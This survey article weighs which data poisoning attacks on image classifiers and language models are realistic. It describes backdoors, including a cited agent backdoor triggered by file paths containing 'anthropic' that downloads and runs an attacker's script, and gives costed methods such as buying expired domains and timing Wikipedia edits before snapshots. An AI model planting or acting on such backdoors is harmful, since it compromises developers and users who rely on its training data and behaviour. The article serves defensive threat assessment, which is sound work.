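# Which data poisoning threats are realistic enough to prioritize

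## What data poisoning is and what makes an attack realistic

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may add new examples, change existing ones, or change only the labels, if the data has them. Poisoning happens before anyone uses the model, unlike attacks on a finished system such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). Research on poisoning began more than fifteen years ago with machine learning in computer security, and it now covers language models trained on trillions of words of web text. Researchers disagree about which published attacks a real adversary could carry out, and much of the disagreement is about where training data comes from and who can add to or change it.

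### From web page to trained model

A large language model gets most of its text from the web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has grown since 2007, and a few, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Raw crawl data makes poor training material, so developers put it through data curation: extraction, filtering, deduplication and sometimes rewriting. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents these steps for a public dataset drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The team extracted the main text from each page, dropped adult sites with a blocklist, kept only pages that a classifier scored as English, and removed repetitive or low-quality text. That left about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Deduplication, which targeted documents at least 75% alike and kept one from each cluster,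 cut the total to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion.

Curation removes much of what an attacker might plant. Deduplication would reduce a thousand copies of the same page within a snapshot to one document. But Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately because this gave them better models, so a page that stays online for years can enter the dataset several times. The filters also weren't designed to stop attackers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that they score whole documents. They do not look for a planted passage inside an otherwise ordinary page.

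Rewriting can happen on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for which an outside company, DatologyAI, curated all the pretraining data. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

Image models often learn from datasets that a maintainer publishes as a list of web addresses with captions. Each user of the list downloads the pictures later, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries. Anyone who controls an address on the day of the download can change the picture, but not the caption.

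Models are trained in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of fully open models. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, maths and question answering, and then on up to 100 billion more to accustom them to long documents. Fine-tuning follows, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards good attempts. The fine-tuning sets are small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that follows most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. About one in seven of the example answers (302,406) come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary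 users and a chatbot.

Outsiders know much less about the training data of the largest commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude 4 was trained on public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and text generated by Anthropic. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026, more than two years in which a crawler could have picked up a planted page. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation of Anthropic's summary, notes that the summary describes no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl. In its public summary of GPT-5.5's training content, OpenAI also names Common Crawl, but otherwise refers only generally to third-party text and image-text datasets that go through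 quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. This secrecy hinders outside reviewers, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to know which pages will be used for training.

The people who could tamper with the data differ from stage to stage. An outsider can put up a web page, comment on someone else's, edit Wikipedia, buy an expired domain that still appears in a list of image URLs, or chat with a system whose developer trains on user conversations. Contractors write and rank answers for fine-tuning. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations also get instruction examples from crowdsourcing and open-source communities, and find them hard to vet. Suppliers may have more access. A curation company handles the whole pretraining set, and a firm that takes over the training controls the entire process. *Wild Patterns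 Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), treats this last case separately. An insider at the developer can alter data after the filters have run.

Fewer attackers can reach the later stages of this pipeline, but text inserted there has to pass fewer filters and survive less further training. Researchers disagree about how rare late access is. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that developers usually curate fine-tuning data privately and keep it safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) think an adversary could infiltrate the contractors, though they note that this route has been studied less.

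### What the attacker wants

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by goal. An availability attack lowers the model's performance in general. In their example, an attacker adds training samples that shift a street-sign classifier's boundary between stop signs and speed limits until the classifier mixes up the two.

A targeted attack changes a model's behaviour only on chosen inputs or topics, and it needs no special signal to set it off. Graf and colleagues planted short questions and answers praising Citroën over Renault, aiming to make a model trained on them favour Citroën whenever someone compared the two.

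A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, the model writes normally until it meets a particular string, and then it produces gibberish. They call this a denial-of-service attack, but it differs from an availability attack because a user who never types the string notices nothing. Triggers can also be ordinary text, and the planted behaviour can be an action. Hu and colleagues trained models to run commands on a computer. In the poisoned models, any file path containing the word "anthropic" was the trigger for downloading and running a script from the attacker's server. The poisoned and clean models scored about the same on capability tests without the trigger.

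An attack's chance of success depends partly on its goal. Developers test a model before release, so they will usually notice an attack that makes it worse at everything, but the same tests can miss a backdoor.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, what they can change and what they want. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model and the training method, while a black-box attacker lacks some or all of this knowledge and may have to practise on a stand-in model. Cinà and colleagues defend the white-box assumption as a useful worst case for testing defences, but grant that it does not always match practice. An attacker's capability is how much of the data they can alter, and whether they can alter only the labels, only the inputs, or both.

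Recent work on web data makes very different assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little skill or money who knows exactly which web addresses to target, because the maintainer has published the list. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker without a list, who can post on websites as any visitor can and test the text against publicly released filtering tools, but must hope that a crawler collects it. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's architecture, data mixture or chat format, but who can insert up to 0.1% of all pretraining tokens. That is a lot of capability for an attacker with so little knowledge, so a reader who checks only one of the two will misjudge how hard the attack is.

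### The chain an attack must complete

A realistic attack must meet five conditions. The attacker needs access to a source of the training data. The data they plant must end up in the final training set, and the chance of this is called the inclusion probability. The model must learn the intended behaviour from the amount that gets in. The behaviour must persist, meaning that enough of it remains after further training on clean data. Finally, the attacker must gain more than they would by other means, because people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*).

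Each condition presupposes the ones before it, so the chances multiply. Graf and colleagues write the early part of the chain as a product:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

Here "injectable" means that the page accepts the attacker's text, and "captured" means that the text is still there after crawling and extraction. Enough attempts will make up for a low probability of inclusion, and someone with posting software can try another page with almost no effort. The attacker cannot make up for a low probability of learning or persistence this way, because they cannot rerun the developer's training.

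Most papers test one step of an attack and assume the others would work. Carlini and colleagues complained in 2023 that a vast literature starts by assuming the attacker can modify the dataset, and they tested only that assumption. Later experiments cover more of the steps, though which steps they cover varies.

| Study | Tested | Assumed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Access to, and inclusion in, datasets with public address lists or predictable snapshots | Learning and persistence, for which they rely on earlier papers |
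| Graf and colleagues | Inclusion, by simulation on real crawled pages; learning and persistence in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters | Posting on live websites; commercial curation pipelines |
| Souly and colleagues | Learning, in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Access and inclusion; persistence through realistic fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Learning and persistence, in models of up to 4 billion parameters | Access and inclusion |

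The table omits gain over other methods, which is the hardest condition to test in a laboratory. For example, to use a backdoor triggered by a rare string against a model that browses the web, the attacker must place the string on a page the model will read. Someone who can do that could instead write instructions to the model on the same page, without poisoning the model.

This division of labour is why two sound studies can seem to disagree. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning large models may be easier than people believed, while Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume attackers can do more than is realistic. Both can be right because they studied different things. Souly and colleagues counted how many poisoned documents an attack needs once they are in the training set, and Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners about who can access their data and models.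 Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack from end to end.

### Share or count

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the poison budget, the amount of training data the attacker must control. Older work mostly measures it as a share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues argue for measuring it as a number of documents, because they planted their gibberish backdoor in models of several sizes with 250 documents. The choice hardly matters for a small dataset, but at the scale of a current language model it determines whether the attack sounds feasible.

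The figures below are illustrative, not experimental results. They assume a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb and of the corpus behind Meta's Llama 3, and poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in Souly and colleagues. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the Llama 3 corpus as a reference point when aiming for about 20 trillion tokens for a Japanese model.

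| Poison budget | Tokens | Documents | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the data | 15 billion | about 8.9 million | 0.1% |
| 500 documents | 840,000 | 500 | 0.0000056% |
| 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 | 0.0000028% |

An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of the training data has to write and place millions of documents and get them all past curation. If a few hundred documents are enough, the attacker has to place less than a million tokens, which one person with a text generator could produce in an afternoon. More training data makes the attacker's job bigger only if success depends on the poisoned share. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, the job stays the same size and there are more places to plant the text. The largest run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens, so the lower rows show what a fixed count would mean at 15 trillion tokens,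 but not whether the attack would work at that scale.

The number of poisoned documents also means little without the size of the dataset, the length of the documents and the training stage at which they enter. In their smallest test, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues, but these were shorter, at about 200 tokens each. Together they came to 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of 100 billion. As for the training stage, 250 items would be a tiny share of a pretraining set but about 0.012% of the 2.1 million example answers in the Olmo 3 recipe.

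### Three views of the threat

Some argue that research attacks assume unrealistically capable attackers. Grosse and colleagues found that companies often restrict access to their training data, while many published attacks require altering a larger share of it than an outsider plausibly could. On this view, defenders who base their priorities on the literature will spend effort on attackers who do not exist.

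Those who disagree argue that cheap attacks are already practical, at least on data from the open web. Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of either of two large image datasets would cost $60. The 250-document result suggests that a small amount of poisoned data may be enough, in which case an attacker would not need much money or any inside knowledge.

Others doubt that the question has a general answer, because exposure depends on the organisation. A laboratory that crawls the open web may take in data from any site owner or commenter, while a manufacturer that trains on readings from its own machines may take in none from outsiders. On this view, each developer would have to work out who can write to its data before it could rank the threats.

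## The case that research attacks assume too much

Sceptics argue that researchers often give the attacker powers few real attackers would have, though they don't deny that poisoning works in the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues, whose 2022 survey sorts about 45 attacks on image classifiers, list unrealistic threat models first among the field's limits. They wrote that it was unknown how well such attacks work against production systems, and asked researchers to make assumptions less favourable to the attacker. Several of the same researchers repeat this criticism in a shorter article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), and doubt that the stronger attacks can scale to large models.

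The two papers object to four assumptions: that the attacker controls much of the data, knows the victim's model, knows the exact input the model is meant to get wrong, and has enough computing power. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns image classifiers, the main subject of poisoning research at the time. This evidence is now dated, and it applies to attacks on language models only where those attacks depend on the same assumptions.

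### Control of a large share of the data

The clearest examples are availability attacks on deep neural networks. Two methods in the survey, by Feng and colleagues and by Fowl and colleagues, add faint noise to training images and leave the labels correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. A model trained on these images does badly on ordinary ones. Because each image changes so little, the attacker has to alter almost the whole training set. Cinà and colleagues find it unsurprising that poisoning works when the attacker controls that much of the data. An attacker can also alter a few images heavily, but the methods for this were built for small models. The survey left open whether anyone could seriously degrade a deep network by poisoning a realistic share of its training data.

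Even the lower poisoning rates in this literature are high for web data. In the survey's table of attacks, "small" means anything up to 10% of the training set. To check how much a single source might supply, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues searched Google Images for ten everyday things, such as frogs and trucks, and counted where the first 100 results came from (*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, 2021). The largest source supplied 5 to 14 of the 100 images, depending on the search. The paper also notes that poisoning 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 classes means poisoning 0.01% of the whole. Carlini and colleagues later put the cost of poisoning that share at $60. The objection is therefore strong against attacks that need 10% of the data but weak against those that need 0.01%.

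The most detailed version of the objection concerns federated learning, in which many devices train one model. The server sends the current model to a sample of devices, each device trains it on its own data and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word this way. An attacker who controls some phones can feed them bad data, while an attacker who breaks into the software can send the server any update they like, which researchers call model poisoning.

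*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier work on availability attacks in this setting assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which for Gboard would be a million phones and 100,000 respectively. It estimates that a phone to tamper with costs about $25, so 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost over $6 billion, though an attacker might rent hijacked phones instead.

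They then ran attacks at these lower shares, including stronger ones they designed themselves. The table shows the model's accuracy when the server averages the updates with no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
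| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but less so for model poisoning, which cut accuracy on the first dataset by 10 points with one device in ten thousand compromised. They also argue that a fall from 85% to around 80% would matter commercially and might go unnoticed for a long time, so it is odd to treat a 10-point fall as reassuring.

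The results with simple defences are more convincing. With defences such as norm-bounding, in which the server shrinks any update above a fixed size before averaging, attackers who held 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Capping how much data each device may contribute also worked well against data poisoning. When the participants were a group of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks, data poisoning had no effect even without a defence.

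The ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% come from earlier surveys and discussions with federated-learning specialists, so they are expert judgement rather than measurements. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gave them a good view of production systems but also an interest in the answer. The ceilings rest on the assumption that the provider can already keep out large numbers of fake accounts. The experiments covered only availability attacks, so they do not show whether a backdoor would get through. The ceilings also do not apply to web data, because an attacker can publish a page without taking over a phone.

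Worst-case assumptions are usually justified as a way to test defences, and Cinà and colleagues accept this. But planning for the worst case can lower a model's accuracy or require more computation. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under various defences when nobody was attacking. Krum, a rule designed for many hostile devices, lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9%, while norm-bounding did not lower it. Some of the other elaborate rules lost little accuracy but needed more computation. A provider who planned for the 25% attacker could end up with a much worse model and no real gain in security.

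### Knowledge of the victim's model

Many targeted attacks on image classifiers work only if the attacker has a copy of the victim's network, or something close to it. One well-known method is feature collision. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it decides on a label. The attacker picks a target, such as a particular photograph of an aeroplane, and takes a harmless picture of a frog. They then adjust the frog's pixels until its features match those of the aeroplane. The victim trains on the altered picture with its correct label, "frog", and afterwards classifies the aeroplane as a frog too. If f is the part of the network that computes features, t the target and b the original frog, the attacker looks for a picture x that minimises

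‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features together. The second, weighted by β, keeps the picture looking like a frog. The attacker cannot calculate the first term without f. If the victim uses a different network or keeps training f, the features may drift apart, causing the attack to fail.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much published attacks depended on details like these. They tested four attacks, which were feature collision, convex polytope (which surrounds the target's features with several poisoned pictures), and two backdoor attacks that hide or disguise the trigger in the training images. They first rebuilt each attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and kept close to the original setup. They ran 100 trials per attack with randomly chosen targets, while the original papers had sometimes used only ten trials or a single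 pair of classes. Then they changed one part of the setup at a time. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common training methods | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a popular network | 4% | 88% (already used) | 80% | 18% |
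| Attacker does not know the network | 4% | 16% | 86% (already unknown) | 2% |

"Common training methods" here means that the victim rescaled the pixel values, randomly cropped and flipped the pictures, and trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for image models. None of this was a defence. The victims did what most practitioners did anyway, and three of the four attacks nearly stopped working. (The 12% for convex polytope comes from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 19%.)

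Some of the attacks also altered images more noticeably than their inventors claimed. Feature collision did not strictly limit how much an image could change, and one cat became unrecognisable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value at 8 out of 255, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 7%.

In one case, a more realistic setup helped the attacker. Convex polytope's success rate rose to 100% when the victim had pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, though the attacker still had the victim's feature extractor. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can also compensate by preparing the poison against several networks at once. With 250 poisoned pictures in a fine-tuning set of 2,500, this raised feature collision's success rate from 17% to 69% against networks the attacker had not seen. However, this attacker must control much more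 of the data, in this case a tenth of the fine-tuning set.

The same experiments showed a problem with stating the poison budget as a percentage of the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 pictures to 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%, while the convex polytope attack's fell from 100% to 26%. Because the same percentage gave such different results, it is hard to call any percentage realistic or unrealistic without knowing the size of the dataset.

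### The cost of computing the poison

The most effective poison is hard to calculate because the attacker has to predict the outcome of someone else's training. Cinà and colleagues write the problem for an availability attack as one optimisation inside another:

choose δ to maximise L(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises ℒ(D ∪ D_p(δ), θ)

Here D is the clean data, D_p(δ) is the attacker's data after changes δ, and θ* is the victim's model parameters after training on both. L is the model's error on clean test examples V. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a chosen wrong answer on particular examples and normal behaviour on the rest. Either way, the attacker has to work out how each change to the poison changes the trained model.

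The direct method uses a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter in the model. A model with a million parameters needs a matrix with a trillion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Both papers from 2022 concluded that this required too many computing resources for modern networks, and that the less demanding shortcuts were easier to defeat.

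Attackers had already found a better shortcut by then. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced gradient matching, which avoids simulating the victim's training. Suppose the attacker could slip the target picture into the training set with the wrong label. Training would then push the model's parameters in a certain direction, the gradient, until the model learned the wrong label. Human checkers would catch such a picture. So the attacker makes tiny changes to other, correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points the same way. They minimise

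1 − cos(gradient of the mislabelled target, sum of the gradients of the poisoned pictures)

which is close to zero when the two directions agree. The victim trains normally on the poisoned pictures and learns to misclassify a target that was never in the training set.

The attacker needs one trained model, which can be public, and computes only on the pictures they intend to poison. Geiping and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a dataset of over a million pictures. The computation took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and they estimate that the best earlier method would have taken more than 500 days. With 0.05% of the pictures poisoned, and each pixel value changed by at most 8 steps, the attack worked 80% of the time on a network trained from scratch. With 0.1% poisoned, they also compromised several other popular networks.

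This removes the objection about cost for image classifiers and greatly weakens the one about share. The attack can also be adapted to common training methods. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and flipping by the victim cut the attack's success from 100% to 33%, but success rose back to 91% when the attacker accounted for them while preparing the poison.

Poisoning still worked less well when the attacker didn't know what type of network the victim would train. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker prepares poison on one type of network and tries it on three types, each trained from scratch, with 1% of the data poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on average, and the other five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gradient matching's success ranged from 45% on the type of network the attacker had used to 8% on the least similar type. Geiping and colleagues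 reached 41% by preparing the poison on a mixture of all three types, but an attacker would have to guess which types to include. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. The model ranked the wrong label first in one run out of five and among its top five answers in every run. This test used a single target and larger pixel changes than the 80% result, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

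### Knowledge of the exact input

Gradient matching still requires the attacker to choose the target picture in advance. Cinà and colleagues single out feature collision and gradient matching because researchers tested each attack on the same pictures they had prepared it for. The attack might fail on a slightly different photograph of the same object.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a very mild change, flipping the target image horizontally. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's fell from 88% to 40%. They did not run this test on gradient matching, which may be more or less sensitive to the flip.

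How much this matters depends on who supplies the picture. Someone who wants a particular image file to get past an upload filter can send exactly that file. The objection is strongest for physical objects, such as the suitcase Geiping and colleagues use to illustrate their threat model. In their example, a traveller wants a security system to classify a certain suitcase as safe, but the system at the airport would take a new picture, at an angle and in lighting the traveller could not have known months earlier.

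### Attacks the criticism does not reach

By 2022, critics had shown that availability attacks that require poisoning nearly all the training data were unrealistic. They had also cast serious doubt on feature collision and related attacks, at least when the victim trains from scratch with ordinary methods. Availability attacks on large federated systems looked unpromising against even a simple defence. Gradient matching remained a threat to digital images that the attacker can choose in advance.

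This criticism hardly applies to the simplest backdoors. In Gu and colleagues' 2017 method, the attacker adds a visible mark, such as a yellow sticker, to some of the training pictures and changes their labels. A model trained on them learns to associate the sticker with the new label. The attacker does no optimisation and does not have to know the future input, because they can put a sticker on anything later. In their shorter article, Cinà and colleagues say the method requires "virtually no knowledge" of the target model and call it relevant in practice for that reason.

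Anyone who looks through the data may notice this method's stickers and wrong labels. Researchers developed invisible triggers and correctly labelled poison largely to get past such checks, and these refinements account for much of the computation and inside knowledge that the sceptics object to. An attacker whose victim does not inspect the data does not need these refinements.

Nobody can read through trillions of words of web text, so someone attacking a language model's pretraining has little need to hide the poison from human reviewers. During pretraining the model learns to continue documents, so whoever writes a document supplies both the trigger and the response and has no separate label to falsify. A text trigger is also identical every time it appears, whereas a sticker looks different in each photograph. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor simply by putting the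 trigger in front of nonsense. Objections about architecture, exact inputs and computing power are weak against this kind of attack.

They also fail against a malicious company that trains a model for a customer, because the customer hands over both the data and the architecture.

Some of the newer work is still open to the objection that it assumes the attacker controls too large a share of the training data. Hu and colleagues answer the complaint that attacks assume too much knowledge, but their attack requires poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, and the sceptics of 2022 could fairly ask who would write and place that much text.

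## The case that cheap attacks on web data are practical

Sceptics ask how an outsider would get enough poison into a training set. Carlini and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) looked for public datasets where an attacker could be sure of planting poisoned data, and found two weaknesses. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list is published. Others are built from snapshots, taken on a schedule, of pages that anyone can edit.

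A published list or timetable lets the attacker know in advance which pages matter or when someone will copy them.

### Buying expired domains

LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of 408 million images. Maintainers publish addresses rather than the images themselves because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns. Months or years may pass between when a maintainer collects an address and when a user downloads from it. If the content changes in between, the maintainer and the user see different datasets under the same name. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this gap split-view poisoning.

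The simplest way to change the content is to own the domain. If a domain's holder stops paying for it, anyone can register the name. The new owner controls what every old address on that domain returns for as long as they keep paying, so they don't need to know when a victim will download. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier frauds that used the expired domains of defunct banks and of sites that supplied code to other websites.

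A standard check would stop this attack. The maintainer could publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, beside the picture's address. The user's download program would recompute the hash and discard any picture that did not match. When Carlini and colleagues first surveyed ten datasets, only two small collections of celebrity faces came with hashes. For each of these two, they found that only one of the six most popular download scripts could check the hashes.

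To price the attack, they looked up the domains in May and August 2022 and counted a domain as expired only if every lookup failed. They then checked which expired domains registrars were selling, excluded those held by speculators, and calculated how many pictures an attacker could control for a given sum by buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar first. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M, a similar list of 747 million pictures (about 75,000).

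The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets. The shares and download rates come from the paper, and the approximate picture counts are each share multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Entries | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 | at least 7 |
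| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 | at least 10 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | 55,000 | no figure |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 | at least 7 |

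FaceScrub is the most exposed dataset by percentage, but 0.61% of it is only 600 pictures. The same money buys hundreds of times as many pictures in LAION-2B-en, although they make up a share sixty times smaller. A bigger dataset is therefore no harder to poison if the attack needs a fixed number of pictures.

Older lists of image addresses tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper. They checked it on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

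### Who still downloads the lists

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset that links to it. To test this, the team bought six domains for each of the ten datasets, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded the requests they received for a year from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image.

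About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. The team counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures the team controlled in a dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of that address's requests also had to be for pictures in the dataset. Many of the requests followed the random order of the dataset's list, which is hard to explain unless the visitors were downloading the dataset. By this strict test, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

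The count probably misses some people, because it excludes anyone who spreads a download over several internet addresses or fetches only part of a list. Carlini and colleagues think the largest lists had so few full downloads because people mostly use them as a source for smaller collections, such as LAION-Aesthetics.

But an internet address does not show who downloaded the data or whether they trained a model on it, so a student's abandoned project counts the same as a company's product. Each of the 800 downloads was a chance to poison someone's copy of the data, but together they could have led to very few deployed models.

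### What a thousand pictures can do

Carlini and colleagues mainly studied access, but they also ran one experiment on whether a model would learn from this kind of poison. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. It turns each picture and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for a picture and its caption closer together. Earlier attacks on such models had used datasets of about 3 million pictures and let the attacker write the captions. In this experiment, the dataset was more than a hundred times larger and the attacker could not change the captions.

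They got round this by looking for captions that already mentioned the label they wanted. For "apple", for example, they would find 1,000 captions that mentioned apples and belonged to pictures on domains for sale. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated one. The model was therefore trained on that picture paired with 1,000 captions about apples. They then had it classify the picture using ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The attack succeeded for 60% of the ten labels they tried.

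In a second set of attacks, they placed ten harmless pictures under captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, so that the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion would reject the pictures. This worked for 90% of the pictures according to the paper's appendix, and more than 90% according to its main text. Each attack changed 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each set of ten attacks would have cost at most $1,000.

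This answers several of the sceptics' objections. The attacker computes nothing, needs no copy of the victim's network, and changes a far smaller share of the data than the attacks in the 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues do. The victim trains from scratch on a real web dataset.

The success rates are rough, though. Training a model on 400 million pictures is expensive, so the team put all the attacks into a single training run. The 60% success rate means six labels out of ten. The team tested each attack only on the picture it had planted, a limit that also applies to gradient matching. The attack on the filter got harmless pictures blocked, which a censor or a vandal might want, but the team did not try to get unsafe pictures through.

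The captions also limit which targets an attacker can choose. Carlini and colleagues picked labels that appeared at least 1,000 times in captions on cheap domains. Sixty dollars buys forty times as many pictures as one of these attacks needs, but few of their captions may mention the attacker's intended target.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second attack needs only a few minutes of control over a page. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site. It instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition, and developers train on these. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a snapshot is unlikely to capture a malicious edit made at a random time. But if it does, the edit stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit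 so that the snapshot captures it before an editor can remove it.

The timing is fairly predictable because the snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. A snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, but the team could use earlier snapshots to predict to within about half an hour when the program would reach most articles.

An edit can still fail in two ways. It may come too late, after the program has read the article, or so early that an editor removes it first. For any one article, the chance of success is

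P(edit in snapshot) = P(edit made before the article is read) × P(edit not reverted before then)

The team calculated this chance for each article and averaged it over all articles, using the timing that gave the best result. To measure how long bad edits survive, they searched 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history for reversions, which they identified from editors' comments. Half of the reversions came within about five minutes, but roughly a third took more than an hour. The average chance of success was 6.5%.

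Carlini and colleagues present this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. To reach it, someone would have to edit every article within a day without getting blocked, which they say editing limits and bans would probably prevent. The figure makes more sense as a success rate, with about one well-timed edit in fifteen ending up in the snapshot. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take some 3,800 edits in a day, which Wikipedia's editors would probably notice. Poisoning a few chosen articles looks much easier, especially since an attacker could try each one more than once, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

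The 6.5% estimate is also conservative about timing. The team did not know exactly when the program had read each article, so they used whichever end of the possible range was worse for the attacker. However, for ethical reasons they made no edits themselves, so the estimate has not been tested with a real attack. It also assumes that editors would treat a poisoner's edits like any others, but they might take much longer to remove a subtle false statement from a quiet page than a rude word from a popular one.

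Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed. In the same calculation for 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median success rate of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Snapshots of smaller editions take less time and run more regularly, so their timing is easier to predict. Training sets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. In English, Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later public collection of text.

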